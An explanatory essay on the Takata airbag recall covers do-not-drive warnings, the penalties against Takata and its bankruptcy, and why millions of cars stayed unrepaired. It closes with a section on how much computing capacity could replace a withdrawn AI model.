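The Ranger was a different problem because no inflator had ruptured in Takata's tests, which implied a rupture rate far too low to justify switching off the airbag. But Ford said the tested inflators came from 2004 and 2005 trucks, so they were weaker evidence about the 2006 model in which the driver died. An NHTSA spokesman conceded that the agency might never learn why that inflator ruptured, Claims Journal reported.

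Ford and Mazda did not tell owners of certain 2006 trucks to stop driving them until early 2018, when they offered free towing and loan cars. Few owners responded at first, and NHTSA issued a second public plea. By then Ford had dealt with 49.2 percent of 33,320 Rangers, leaving about 17,000, and Mazda had dealt with 58 percent of 2,205 B-Series pickups, according to NHTSA's *Low Completion Rates on 'Do Not Drive' Warning*.

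The repair rate for the Rangers rose from 6 percent in January 2018 to 82 percent in October, NHTSA reported at the end of that year. For the high-risk Hondas it had reached 96 percent. The warning does not explain all of the Rangers' increase. Ford had spent much of 2017 waiting for an approved replacement, so the 6 percent rate partly reflects a lack of parts. The warning, the towing, the loan cars and a publicity campaign also came within a few months of each other, and nobody can separate their effects. Still, the result shows that most owners of twelve-year-old pickups would bring them in when they had a strong reason and an easy way to do so.

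### The later warnings

Four more carmakers issued do-not-drive warnings between 2023 and 2026. The table gives the number of unrepaired vehicles, except for the Ford and Mazda figure, which includes trucks already repaired.

| Date | Carmaker | Vehicles | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Honda (warning by NHTSA) | Certain 2001–2003 Hondas and Acuras | about 313,000 |
| Early 2018 | Ford and Mazda | Certain 2006 Rangers and B-Series pickups | 35,525 |
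| May 2023 | BMW | Older cars with the most dangerous inflators | about 90,000 |
| January 2024 | Toyota | 2003–2004 Corolla and Matrix, 2004–2005 RAV4 | about 50,000 |
| May 2024 | Nissan | Certain 2002–2006 models | not stated |
| February 2026 | FCA | All vehicles with an unrepaired Takata recall | about 225,000 |

The later warnings were based on the cars' age. Toyota (2024) said its cars were now old enough that a rupture was more likely, and NHTSA said the BMWs had an increasing chance of failure. An owner who was right to keep driving in 2015 could therefore be wrong to drive the same car with the same inflator eight years later.

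The instructions also became stricter. In 2016 NHTSA let Honda owners drive to the dealer, but in 2024 Toyota asked owners not to drive their cars at all. It offered to tow the car, collect it or send a technician to the owner's home. A single trip adds very little risk. Even at a rupture rate of 50 percent, the chance of dying from a rupture during an ordinary day's driving is about one in 1.5 million. Towing and home repairs probably saved more lives by making the repair convenient than by avoiding the drive to the dealer.

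In the United States, do-not-drive warnings generally came when owners could get a repair. NHTSA says cars under these warnings "can and should be repaired immediately". In 2015 and 2016, when millions of owners could not count on getting a part, the agency let them decide whether to park their cars. This was reasonable for cars with an average rupture rate, but owners of the most dangerous cars who could not get parts received the mildest advice while facing the longest exposure.

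However, a broader warning in those years might not have worked. In 2014 Michelle Krebs, an analyst at AutoTrader.com, thought people had heard about so many recalls that they were probably ignoring them. Telling 19 million households to park their cars, when most faced a risk of around one in 740,000 a year, would have made that worse. It would also have given the owners of the dangerous Hondas no reason to think the message was especially meant for them.

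That argument is much weaker now. More than five million cars in the United States still had defective Takata airbags in February 2026, according to figures from the vehicle-history company CARFAX in Carrier Management. Before FCA's announcement, about 630,000 vehicles were under do-not-drive warnings of any kind, including some unrelated to Takata, so at least four million unrepaired cars had no such warning. Nearly all the inflators in unrepaired cars are now past the age at which NHTSA expected them to become dangerous in the hottest states. Where parts are in stock, the other carmakers have little reason not to follow FCA, at least for cars that have spent years in those states.

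### Citroën's stop-driving orders in Europe

In May 2024 Citroën's parent company, Stellantis, told owners of about 600,000 C3 and DS3 hatchbacks, mainly in southern Europe, to stop driving them immediately, before it could repair all the cars. Many owners then waited weeks or months for a repair and complained that they could not get a loan car. Stellantis widened the order in stages. In June 2025 an inflator ruptured in a C3 in Reims, in northern France, and killed the driver. The French transport minister demanded that the remaining cars come off the road, and Stellantis extended the order to every C3 and DS3 in Europe with a Takata inflator, adding more than 400,000 cars.

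The death in Reims supports the decision to include the north, where the inflators also age, though more slowly. The order also avoided the weakness of the American advice by giving owners of dangerous cars a clear instruction even when no part was ready. But it shifted the burden of the shortage onto them. Someone who needs a car to get to work and can get neither a part nor a loan car may keep driving, in which case the order doesn't protect them. Stellantis could have made the order easier to obey by securing loan cars first for the owners who faced the longest waits.

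## Why Takata was kept in production

Owners waiting for a repair depended on Takata, which had caused the defect, because it still made some of the replacement inflators and assembled the kits that contained its rivals' inflators. Shutting it down would have interrupted both supplies, but while it stayed open it kept making PSAN inflators. Between 2015 and 2018, NHTSA, a criminal court, a bankruptcy court and the carmakers all made decisions about Takata's future, and none of them stopped PSAN production immediately.

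### The consent order of 2015

NHTSA settled its case against Takata on November 3, 2015, the day it issued the Coordinated Remedy Order. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Takata admitted that it had not reported information about the defects within the five working days the law allows. It accepted a $200 million penalty, the largest NHTSA had ever imposed, but most of it was conditional.

| Amount | When Takata had to pay |
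|---|---|
| $70 million | In six installments from February 2016 to October 2020 |
| $60 million | $10 million for each of six phase-out deadlines it missed |
| $70 million | In steps of $5 million to $20 million, if it signed new PSAN contracts or NHTSA found further violations |

NHTSA said it had based the amount on Takata's cooperation, its dismissal of some employees, the cost of carrying out the order and the factors listed in the statute. It did not mention the supply of parts. The law may have limited the cash portion. At the time, NHTSA could collect at most $35 million for a related series of late defect reports and another $35 million for a related series of failures to keep records or provide information. Together these equal the $70 million cash portion. The match could be a coincidence, since NHTSA might have treated the late reports behind six different recalls as separate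 series.

The phase-out applied to PSAN inflators that Takata supplied without a drying agent for use in the United States, in both new cars and recall repairs. The table shows the largest share of Takata's American supply that these inflators could make up after each deadline.

| Deadline | Driver's inflators | Passenger and side inflators |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2015 | under 50% | no limit |
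| December 31, 2016 | under 10%, none of the batwing type | under 50% |
| December 31, 2017 | none | under 10% |
| December 31, 2018 | none | none |

NHTSA could approve small exceptions to the phase-out schedule for spare parts. In January 2017 Takata's American president certified under penalty of perjury that the company had met the 2016 deadlines (Kennedy 2017, *TK Holdings Inc. Declaration of PSAN Phase Out Compliance*). The $10 million penalty for missing a deadline was probably a weak incentive, because Takata had more than that in daily revenue. NHTSA could also sue to enforce the schedule.

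Takata could not sign new contracts for any type of PSAN inflator, but NHTSA let it keep selling replacement parts of types already under contract and offer desiccated inflators in place of the old ones. It could also keep filling existing contracts for desiccated inflators unless NHTSA later set an end date.

Officials made the order sound stricter than it was. Anthony Foxx, the transportation secretary, told reporters that Takata was "not going to be putting ammonium nitrate in new airbags going forward" (Mays, 2015, *NHTSA Fines Takata Up to $200 Million, Recommends Ban on Ammonium Nitrate*). *U.S. DOT Imposes Largest Civil Penalty in NHTSA's History on Takata* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2015), the official announcement, also described a phase-out of ammonium nitrate inflators without mentioning that the desiccated ones could continue.

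### The criminal plea of 2017

In February 2017 Takata's Japanese parent company pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. It admitted that from 2000 to 2015 it had given carmakers false and manipulated test data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. The $1 billion in penalties consisted of $850 million to carmakers for recall costs, $125 million to people injured by the airbags and a $25 million fine.

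Of the carmakers' share, about $482 million was for the manufacturers that Takata had defrauded, and about $368 million was for all manufacturers that had bought PSAN inflators. Lawyers for some victims objected that carmakers would use the settlement to avoid liability, according to Fortune's *Takata Just Pled Guilty For Its Faulty Air Bags* (2017). They had reason to worry, because vehicle owners were suing several of the same carmakers, alleging that they had used the inflators despite knowing the danger. Judge George Steeh answered that a carmaker could be a victim of Takata's fraud and still face lawsuits over injuries, according to Torque News.

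Sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of up to $1.5 billion. Steeh said that destroying the company would probably have been fair, but he approved a fine of $25 million. Reports differ on why. Associated Press (2017) and Chambers, writing in The Detroit News, reported that he did so for the victims, because a bankrupt Takata could not compensate them. Condon, citing Reuters in *Takata Pleads Guilty to Felony in $1 Billion Settlement*, wrote that bankrupting Takata would delay the replacement of inflators. Torque News, which relied on Automotive News, reported the same concern.

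The concern about parts appears only in reporters' summaries. Steeh's own words, as quoted by Chambers, refer to the interests of victims and carmakers. He may well have given both reasons. He also had less freedom than some reports implied, because prosecutors and Takata had used a type of plea agreement that a judge can accept or reject but not rewrite. He could have raised the fine only by rejecting the deal.

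He was probably right that a maximum fine would have put the company out of business. Earlier that month Takata's board had chosen a buyer, which later agreed to pay $1.588 billion. A fine of $1.5 billion would have used up nearly all of that before the carmakers or anyone else was paid.

Takata paid the fine and the victims' fund in March 2017. The $850 million was due within five days of the company's sale, which had to close by late February 2018. If Takata did not pay, prosecutors could withdraw the agreement and bring new charges. The carmakers therefore needed Takata to survive long enough to find a buyer, as well as to supply parts.

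### How carmakers kept Takata running

On June 25, 2017, TK Holdings and eleven affiliates entered Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it settles its debts. The parent company, Takata, filed for bankruptcy protection in Tokyo. Fortune (2017) cited an estimate that Takata's liabilities totaled $15 billion.

The fullest account of the plan is *Declaration of Scott E. Caudill in Support of Debtors' Chapter 11 Petitions* (Caudill, 2017). Caudill, the chief operating officer of TK Holdings, told the court that liquidation would endanger the supply of parts and the effort to get old inflators off the road. By then Takata had produced more than 63 million replacement kits, about half the number of inflators under recall or due for recall worldwide. He estimated that a carmaker would typically need 18 to 24 months to select and certify another supplier. Caudill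 had good reason to stress the danger because he was asking for the court's help, but his estimate is close to the 17 months Ford planned for its Ranger inflator.

Fourteen carmakers, which had bought about 90 percent of Takata's PSAN inflators, had been negotiating as a group since early 2016. They agreed in principle to support Takata through the bankruptcy in four ways:

- They would pay for parts sooner than their normal terms required.
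- They would limit how much they deducted from those payments for money Takata owed them.
- They would restrict the transfer of work to Takata's competitors while the agreement lasted.
- They would buy materials and finished goods at set prices if certain events occurred.

In return, Takata promised to keep delivering. The carmakers received priority claims on its assets and a right to use its factories and equipment if a default threatened their production. JD Supra reported that the Delaware court approved the arrangement two days after the filing.

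As part of the rescue, the carmakers accepted a restriction on moving work away from Takata, which could not have survived if its customers had left during the negotiations. By accepting it, they agreed to remain dependent on Takata for some months longer.

Carmakers that needed replacement inflators partly financed the restructuring, according to Carrier Management, but even a carmaker that needed no recall parts from Takata had good reason to keep it open. Airbag systems made up only 36 percent of Takata's sales, while seat belts made up 34 percent and steering wheels 17 percent. Takata was usually the only manufacturer of the parts it supplied, and many customers held little stock. According to Caudill, a disruption could have halted production of many of North America's largest vehicle lines.

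The carmakers also made their support conditional on Takata asking the court to pause lawsuits against the carmakers, according to *Takata*, a set of slides by bankruptcy lawyers and advisers. Courts rarely grant such a pause to companies that are not bankrupt. In August 2017 the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, granted one for 90 days and later extended most of it to February 2018. It covered more than 100 injury and economic-loss cases and more than 500 claims under state laws on defective cars, but not the large group of federal cases in Florida. Some injured people therefore had to wait about six months to pursue the carmakers.

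### What the buyer left behind

The buyer was Key Safety Systems, a Michigan-based, Chinese-owned maker of seat belts and airbags. It refused to take on any liability for PSAN inflators, past or future, unless the carmakers covered it in full. The carmakers would not give an unlimited guarantee, but many still needed the inflators, so the parties left the PSAN operations in a separate company, the reorganized TK Holdings.

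Takata was then making PSAN inflators at four plants. Three of them, in Moses Lake, Washington; Monclova, Mexico; and Changxing, China, were to supply the separate company. Moses Lake made all the propellant. Takata expected to end PSAN production at the fourth plant, in Freiberg, Germany, before the sale closed. Key would fit the inflators into airbag modules and assemble the replacement kits. An administrator would run the separate company under a three-member committee, with two members chosen by the carmakers that still needed its inflators.

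Under the plan in Caudill, production would last as long as recall orders required it. If that need ended early, production would still continue until the carmakers' contracts no longer required the inflators or until five years after the plan took effect, whichever came first. In June 2017, Takata said it would make inflators through 2020 and then wind down the business, according to the Cars.com report *Takata Files for Bankruptcy, Recall Repairs to Continue*. These were plans, and production may have ended on a different date.

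The court confirmed the reorganization on February 16, 2018, according to Davis Polk's *Advice to Volkswagen on the global restructuring of Takata*. The sale closed that April, about six weeks later than the plea agreement had originally required. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Key Safety Systems Completes Deal to Acquire Air Bag Maker Takata* cites a Reuters report from the time that the winding down "may take years".

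### Did continued production speed up the repairs?

Keeping Takata in production almost certainly made replacement parts available sooner. If NHTSA had banned Takata's own inflators in late 2015 but let it keep assembling kits around other companies' inflators, output would have fallen from about 2.8 million kits a month to 1.9 million. Even in the best case, 23 million replacements would have taken about 12 months to make instead of 8. Owners whose only approved replacement came from Takata would have waited much longer. Closing the whole company would have reduced supply further, because carmakers would also have lost the kits it assembled with other companies' inflators.

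Fortune reported that regulators had said carmakers were responsible for replacing the airbags whatever happened to Takata. But that responsibility could not make approved inflators available any sooner.

The need for replacements does not justify putting PSAN inflators in new cars. An inflator in a new car does not replace an old one, and if it has no drying agent, it adds to a later recall. Toyota apparently built 4Runners with the old type of inflator until about September 2016, ten months after the consent order. The use of PSAN in new cars may also have continued after the sale. News reports said the remaining business would make replacement inflators, but Caudill told the court that some carmakers also needed PSAN inflators for "series production", meaning new cars.

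The order gives a commercial reason for the gradual phase-out, which Takata agreed to while "considering the commercial needs of its customers". NHTSA added that a phase-out was reasonable given the number of vehicles affected and the slow development of the defect, but it did not address supply more directly.

An immediate ban could have stopped assembly lines until engineers approved other inflators, so some delay was hard to avoid. NHTSA allowed about 26 months for driver's inflators, close to the upper end of Takata's estimate for changing suppliers. It allowed 38 months for passenger and side inflators, which looks too generous. The agency could probably have ended their use in new cars a year earlier while still allowing them as recall replacements, although suppliers were busy and some carmakers might have needed longer.

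### Did dependence protect Takata?

The evidence that concern about the supply of parts influenced Takata's treatment is weakest for the 2015 penalty. Neither the order nor the remarks Mays quoted from Foxx and Rosekind connect the amount to supply, so it is an inference that NHTSA penalized Takata lightly for this reason. In the criminal case, reporters attributed this concern to the judge, but the need to compensate victims would have been reason enough for a small fine. In the bankruptcy, Takata's filing shows that the carmakers' need for parts shaped the rescue.

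Takata's owners gained little from the sale. After the $850 million for carmakers, about $740 million of the sale price was left to put toward debts of roughly $15 billion. The founding family owned most of the shares, which must have been nearly worthless. Michigan Public (2018) reported that Shigehisa Takada, the founder's grandson, stepped down as the sale closed and that the Takata name was to disappear.

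The carmakers did better because they kept their supply of parts, won a pause in many lawsuits and were due most of the criminal payment ($850 million). Their recall costs were still far higher than what they recovered. Steeh said replacing the inflators could cost five to nine times the $850 million.

Dependence on Takata also prolonged the use of phase-stabilized ammonium nitrate (PSAN). The people who planned the separate company knew the risk and intended to set aside money for anyone its future inflators might injure or kill.

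The separation shows that carmakers needed Takata's production lines, workers and approved designs more than they needed Takata as a company. According to Caudill, Takata and many of its customers understood by early 2016 that it would need new capital or a buyer to avoid liquidation. They did not place the inflator business under separate control until April 2018. An earlier separation could have kept the replacements coming without leaving the company that had falsified its test data in charge of making them.

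## Why millions of cars stayed unrepaired after parts became plentiful

When Takata's inflator business came under separate control in April 2018, most owners of recalled cars in the United States could already get a part. A repair also needs an owner who brings the car in, so for each type of inflator

*repairs* = min(*parts*, *owners*)

where *repairs* is the number of inflators dealers can replace in a month, *parts* the number of new inflators they have, and *owners* the number they could replace in the cars that owners bring in. While parts are the smaller number, contacting more owners adds no repairs, and once owners are the smaller number, making more parts adds none.

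The table shows the state of the recall at four dates. The 2015 figures are NHTSA's. The later ones come from Claims Journal, Shepardson's *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates* (2018), and NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021).

| Date | Inflators under recall | Repaired or otherwise accounted for | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 23.4 million | 5.3 million (22.5%) | 18.1 million |
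| September 2017 | 43 million | 18 million (42%) | 25 million |
| October 2018 | 50 million | 33.3 million (67%) | 16.7 million |
| December 2020 | 67 million | about 50 million (75%) | about 17 million |

The recall nearly tripled in size, so the rows do not follow one fixed group of cars. Dealers replaced more than 12 million inflators between 2018 and 2020, but the number remaining barely changed because new recalls kept adding to the total. The completion rate also depends on whether it is measured in inflators or vehicles. In September 2017, carmakers had dealt with 42 percent of the inflators but only 36 percent of the vehicles.

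"Accounted for" also includes cars that nobody repaired. A carmaker may stop pursuing a car that is at least five years old and has gone unregistered for three years in a row, if a national data source confirms that it is out of service. John Buretta, a former federal prosecutor selected by NHTSA and hired by Takata, monitored the recall from December 2015. His *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2018) put the past year's repairs at 7.2 million, or 28 percent of all repairs so far. That implies about 26 million repairs in total, compared with the 33 million inflators in the table, so carmakers had probably counted the other 7 million or so as scrapped, stolen, exported or unreachable.

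Most of those cars were no longer a danger, but their inflators could be if reused in other cars. In March 2017 an inflator ruptured in a 2002 Honda Accord in Las Vegas and badly injured its 18-year-old driver. An insurer had declared the car a total loss in 2015, and someone had then rebuilt it with a salvaged inflator.

### When owners became the limit

Even in 2015, the shortage of parts was only one limit on repairs. *The State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2017) reports that by that November the most successful carmaker had repaired only 41 percent of its recalled cars, despite making repairs for over 18 months without a significant shortage of parts. The next had repaired 22 percent, and several were below 10 percent.

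If every carmaker had reached 41 percent, they would have dealt with about 9.6 million inflators by then instead of 5.3 million. The difference of 4.3 million is about a quarter of the 18.1 million that remained. Even that figure probably overstates the effect of the shortage, because many of the recalls had begun only that May and some carmakers had made little effort to reach owners.

However, 41 percent was a low standard, because most carmakers were then sending owners little more than occasional letters. Recalls that started in 2017, with more frequent contact, achieved as much in two quarters as the earlier ones had in more than five. If carmakers had contacted owners that often in 2015, many more people would have asked for parts that did not exist.

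By November 2017 Buretta thought supply constraints had "largely dissipated", which was true for most cars but not all. In Priority Group 5, whose parts had been due that June, half the carmakers had repaired at least 30 percent of their cars by mid-September, and many of the others were short of parts. The extensions NHTSA granted that November covered about 2.4 million Fords, 1.2 million Mercedes-Benzes and 476,000 BMWs, together equal to about a fifth of the 20 million vehicles still unrepaired. The share of owners without a part may have been higher, since parts for some later groups were not due until 2018.

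A shortage of parts was no longer a good explanation for why the oldest cars remained unrepaired. Carmakers should have had parts for Groups 1 to 3 by the end of 2016, apart from a few extensions. Yet in November 2017 they were only about halfway to NHTSA's target of repairing all those cars by the end of the year, Krisher reported for the Associated Press.

Production figures support the same conclusion. Takata had made more than 63 million replacement kits by June 2017. If the United States received kits in proportion to its share of the recalls, a little over half, it got about 33 million. American dealers had fitted at most 18 million by September. Some of the rest may have gone to other countries or been for the wrong models, but the gap is too wide to be consistent with a general shortage.

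From 2018 on, repairs to nearly all recalled cars were limited by how many owners brought them in. Dealers replaced 7.5 million inflators in 2019, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020), and nearly 5 million in 2020. The pandemic caused part of the drop, because many carmakers stopped contacting owners for about a month that spring. The remaining cars were also the hardest to find.

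In April 2025, CARFAX counted 5.7 million vehicles with defective Takata airbags, nearly 750,000 fewer than a year before, Carrier Management reported. By mid-2026 the count was about 4.8 million, and CARFAX said replacement parts were plentiful. The count is falling by about 12 percent a year, a rate that would halve it in five and a half years. Some of that decline comes from owners scrapping their cars, so the repair rate is lower.

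### Why recalls of old cars stall

Repair rates in recalls of older cars typically level off at about 60 percent, and most recalls never get that far, according to *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020). Krisher gives a normal rate of 75 percent within 18 months for recalls in general. In 2017 more than three quarters of the vehicles in the Takata recalls were over ten years old. Their owners had often bought them second-hand and had never dealt with the carmaker's dealers.

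Many owners of unrepaired cars never received a recall letter. Carmakers took addresses from state registration records, and Buretta found that between 20 and 30 percent of the ownership records for unrepaired older cars changed within a year. Once more than 60 percent of the cars in a recall had been repaired, even frequently updated records were wrong for about half of the remaining cars.

The share of wrong addresses rises as a recall proceeds, because owners with correct addresses get their repairs and drop out of the count. If, hypothetically, a carmaker starts with the wrong address for 20 of every 100 owners, then after 60 of the other 80 have had their repairs, it has the wrong address for half of the 40 who remain. At 80 percent completion, every remaining address would be wrong and another letter would reach none of the owners. A modest error in the records can therefore produce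 the pattern that Buretta found.

Canvassers who visited owners in Houston and South Florida in 2018 found that nearly half of the registration records named the wrong owner or address. In 80 percent of those cases the car had been sold, and in the rest the owner had moved. A car that an insurer has taken over can pass through as many as four resellers before the state records a new owner. Many carmakers also bought a basic data package that listed one contact per car, and wrongly believed they were getting everything the states had.

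Owners who did get a letter had other reasons to ignore it. Some took it for a scam or an attempt to sell them repairs, and some could not read English. Many did not know what an inflator was or that a defective one could kill them. In an October 2018 survey of 262 people driving unrepaired cars, 40 percent blamed inconvenience. The repair normally takes one to three hours, but in other research half of the owners would travel no more than ten miles for it.

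When one carmaker sent people to owners' homes to ask why they had not brought their cars in for repair, 29 percent said the car no longer ran, so the number of unrepaired cars overstates the number of people at risk. Another 29 percent did not understand the urgency, 28 percent did not use dealers, and 14 percent could not do without the car.

The shortage also discouraged some owners from seeking repairs after it ended. Buretta found in 2018 that dealers sometimes told callers parts were unavailable when they were in stock. Other dealers promised to call when the part arrived but never did. Those owners assumed there was still no part or that the repair was not urgent, and they ignored later notices. Carmakers had added to the confusion with letters that announced a dangerous defect but said no repair was available yet.

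### How carmakers reached more owners

More owners got their cars repaired when the recall message came from someone other than the carmaker. By November 2020, motor-vehicle departments in 18 states had put their logos on letters to more than 6.5 million owners. These letters typically raised repairs to two or three times their usual rate for about four weeks. Letters that used an insurer's address records brought in 13 to 20 percent of owners, compared with less than 2 percent for letters that used registration records. Insurers need current addresses to send bills, so their records are more likely to be right.

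Tripling a low repair rate still produces few repairs. Among older cars in Houston whose makers did not take part in a 2018 canvass, dealers repaired about 32 of every 1,000 in nine weeks. If a letter from the state tripled that rate for four weeks, it would add about 28 repairs per 1,000 cars. Sent to 6.5 million owners, such letters might produce about 185,000 extra repairs. That would be well worth the postage, but more than 95 percent of those cars would still be unrepaired after the four weeks.

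Visiting owners at home had a much larger effect per car. In the same nine weeks, carmakers that took part in the canvass made 301 repairs per 1,000 cars, more than nine times the others' rate. Buretta didn't assign carmakers to the two groups at random, so those that joined may also have been making more effort in other ways. But the difference was large, and repairs in three of the neighborhoods fell back to their earlier level when the visits stopped.

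The full series of visits, in Houston and South Florida, showed that the difficulty was finding owners, most of whom agreed to a repair once found. Canvassers looked for 5,120 cars and arranged 1,633 appointments, which led to 1,488 repairs. Those appointments covered 84 percent of the cars for which canvassers had accurate contact information, so they had it for only about 1,900 cars, or 38 percent.

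Mobile repair, in which a technician comes to the owner's home or workplace, removed much of the inconvenience. It accounted for three quarters of the repairs where canvassers could offer it. One carmaker's completion rate was 11 percentage points higher in a canvass with mobile repair than in a similar one without it. The offer also persuaded some owners to get the repair done at a dealer, perhaps because they took the recall more seriously when the company was willing to send someone.

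These methods spread slowly. By the end of 2020, only two carmakers had made mobile repair by dealers work on a large scale. Only one had run a national home-visit program for some of its cars, and it had ended that program earlier in the year. Dealers earned much less from recall repairs than from other work, so they had little reason to send technicians out.

Independent garages saw many of the missing cars but had even less to gain from getting them repaired. Carmakers estimated that millions of unrepaired cars went to such garages each year, yet fewer than 20 percent got the recall repair within 90 days after a carmaker alerted the garage. Programs that paid garages for their help brought in nearly half. Working through garages is a cheap way to reach owners whose recorded addresses are wrong, because they are already there with the car.

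The campaign achieved a much higher completion rate than ordinary recalls of old cars. By December 2020, completion had reached 79 percent in Groups 1 to 10 and more than 80 percent in Groups 1 to 3. Buretta was partly judging the effect of his own recommendations, and the percentages include cars that carmakers had written off. Even so, completion after 18 months was more than twice as high as in recalls of cars of similar age, a difference that is hard to explain by generous counting alone.

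### Compulsion in Australia and Japan

American regulators can order a carmaker to offer a repair but cannot make an owner accept it. Australia and Japan went further in 2018.

Australia's government ordered a compulsory recall that February, covering about 4 million inflators in 3 million vehicles. Carmakers had to replace the inflators by the end of 2020, in stages, starting with the most dangerous. Several states also refused or suspended registration for cars with the worst inflators. By the end, according to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, carmakers had replaced or otherwise accounted for about 99.9 percent. That total included scrapped and stolen cars, as in the United States, and also cases that carmakers were allowed to close after repeated attempts to contact the owner. The actual repair rate was therefore lower, but so few cases remained open that Australia almost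 certainly did better than the United States.

Since May 2018, Japan's transport ministry has refused to pass cars with certain high-risk Takata inflators at the periodic safety inspection until the cars are repaired. A private car needs its first inspection after three years and another every two years after that, and its owner cannot legally drive it without one. Inspectors therefore see nearly every car on the road within two years of such a rule taking effect, even if the carmaker doesn't have the owner's address.

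Australia and Japan both brought in these measures after the worst of the worldwide shortage. Australia's staged schedule gave carmakers time to obtain parts, and Japan limited its rule to the more dangerous inflators. Their experience is good evidence that compulsion can get owners who ignore recall letters to have their cars repaired. It is little guide to 2015, when a similar rule would have taken cars off the road because parts were unavailable.

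### The proposal to tie registration to repair

On December 1, 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of the fund that compensates people injured by Takata inflators, called for similar rules in the United States. He wrote to officials in 56 states and territories, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*. He asked them to require the repair before an owner can renew a registration, pass a safety inspection or transfer ownership. He also urged the 19 carmakers to find the cars' later owners.

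A requirement at transfer would deal with the largest known gap, since most wrong addresses come from sales. It would also put the duty on the seller, whom the carmaker is more likely to know about. A requirement at renewal would reach owners who have kept the same car for years and ignored every notice. Neither would reach people who drive unregistered cars. Some sellers might also avoid the transfer rule by handing over a car without reporting the sale, which would make the records worse.

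The rule would also need an exception for owners who cannot get a part. The 1.1 million Hondas and Toyotas recalled in the United States that November have no replacement parts yet, and their owners should not lose the use of their cars because of it. A state could apply the requirement to a car only after its maker certified that parts were in stock. It could also require the maker to offer mobile repair or a loan car, since the owners most likely to miss a repair often have only one car and little free time.

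With those conditions, the case for the proposal is strong because the repair is free and carmakers have already tried most of the milder methods. There are no reports of a state or territory adopting it. Arizona is considering a more modest plan, a $1.5 million federal grant to remind owners about recalls when they renew their registration, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Federal Grant Could Put Recall Alerts in Front of Arizona Drivers* (2026). The reminders would reach some owners whom letters miss, but those owners could still ignore them.

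### How much of the delay the shortage explains

A rough measure of the delay is the inflator-year, meaning one recalled inflator left unrepaired for one year. The total from October 2015 to mid-2026 is about 160 million inflator-years, assuming that the number of unrepaired inflators changed steadily between the dates in the first table and that the vehicles in CARFAX's later counts averaged 1.25 inflators each. About 40 million of these, or a quarter, came before September 2017.

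The parts shortage probably explains between about 5 and 25 percent of the total delay. The upper estimate assumes that the shortage caused all of the delay before parts became plentiful and none afterward. The lower estimate, around 5 or 6 percent, reflects the shortage's direct share. It is based on the shortage accounting for only about a quarter of the unrepaired inflators in 2015, and on the extensions of November 2017 covering the equivalent of only about a fifth of the unrepaired vehicles. The true figure is probably above the lower estimate because some carmakers lacked parts well into 2018 and owners whom dealers had turned away were harder to bring back.

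The estimate leaves out the years before October 2015, when parts were scarcest but the recall was smaller. It also leaves out inflators that NHTSA had scheduled for later recall. NHTSA might have recalled some of those sooner if parts had been plentiful, though most were in newer cars that were not yet dangerous.

An average also obscures large differences between owners. A Mustang owner in Florida with no approved replacement was delayed entirely by the shortage until the part arrived. By contrast, the shortage explained almost none of the delay for someone who still had an unrepaired 2001 Honda Civic in 2019, unless a dealer had once told them there were no parts.

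Each unrepaired car was also more dangerous during the later delay, because its propellant had kept ageing. When Buretta reported in November 2017 that the shortage was largely over, NHTSA had confirmed 13 deaths in the United States. It has since confirmed 15 more, including two from crashes in Arizona in August and September 2020.

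## What would have to replace a withdrawn AI model

An AI model, like an inflator, could turn out to be dangerous after millions of people already depend on it. Its developer could then withdraw it by ending access, or a government could order the withdrawal. How much this harmed users would depend on substitute capacity, which is how much of the model's work acceptable alternatives could take over in a given time.

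A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text and other data. Most customers never receive the file and instead send requests to a data center, where specialized chips run the model and return its answers. Copying the file costs almost nothing, whereas Takata and its rivals had to manufacture every replacement inflator. But there can be shortages of computing hardware, models of comparable ability, time for each customer to test and integrate a replacement, and people who can still do the work unaided.

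The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026, and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had outgrown its computing capacity, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27 so that other companies could run the model on their own machines. Those companies could easily download a copy, but they would need chips to run it.

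### How much computing capacity is spare

Inference means running a trained model. Engineers measure its output in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips, about 40 percent of all AI computing power, could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run one large model. The estimate depends heavily on how much text comes with each request.

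| Text in each request | Possible output per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, typical of general use | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 tokens, a long agent session | 500 million tokens |

The same chips could therefore replace forty times as much output for a chatbot as for an AI agent working through a large body of software. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. These ranges are so wide that most of the chips could have been spare, or none of them.

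The trend is clearer. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents has since grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which published that estimate on November 18, 2026, puts growth in raw computing power at 2.6-fold. If customers were using only a fifth of the capacity at the end of 2025, demand would catch up in about 18 months with capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, or in about two years with capacity growing 4.6-fold. More efficient models could postpone that date, but they also add to demand by making new uses affordable.

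Developers already have trouble finding enough hardware. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic buys costlier short-term computing when demand exceeds its long-term supply, and it had spent $5.0 billion on this in a single quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

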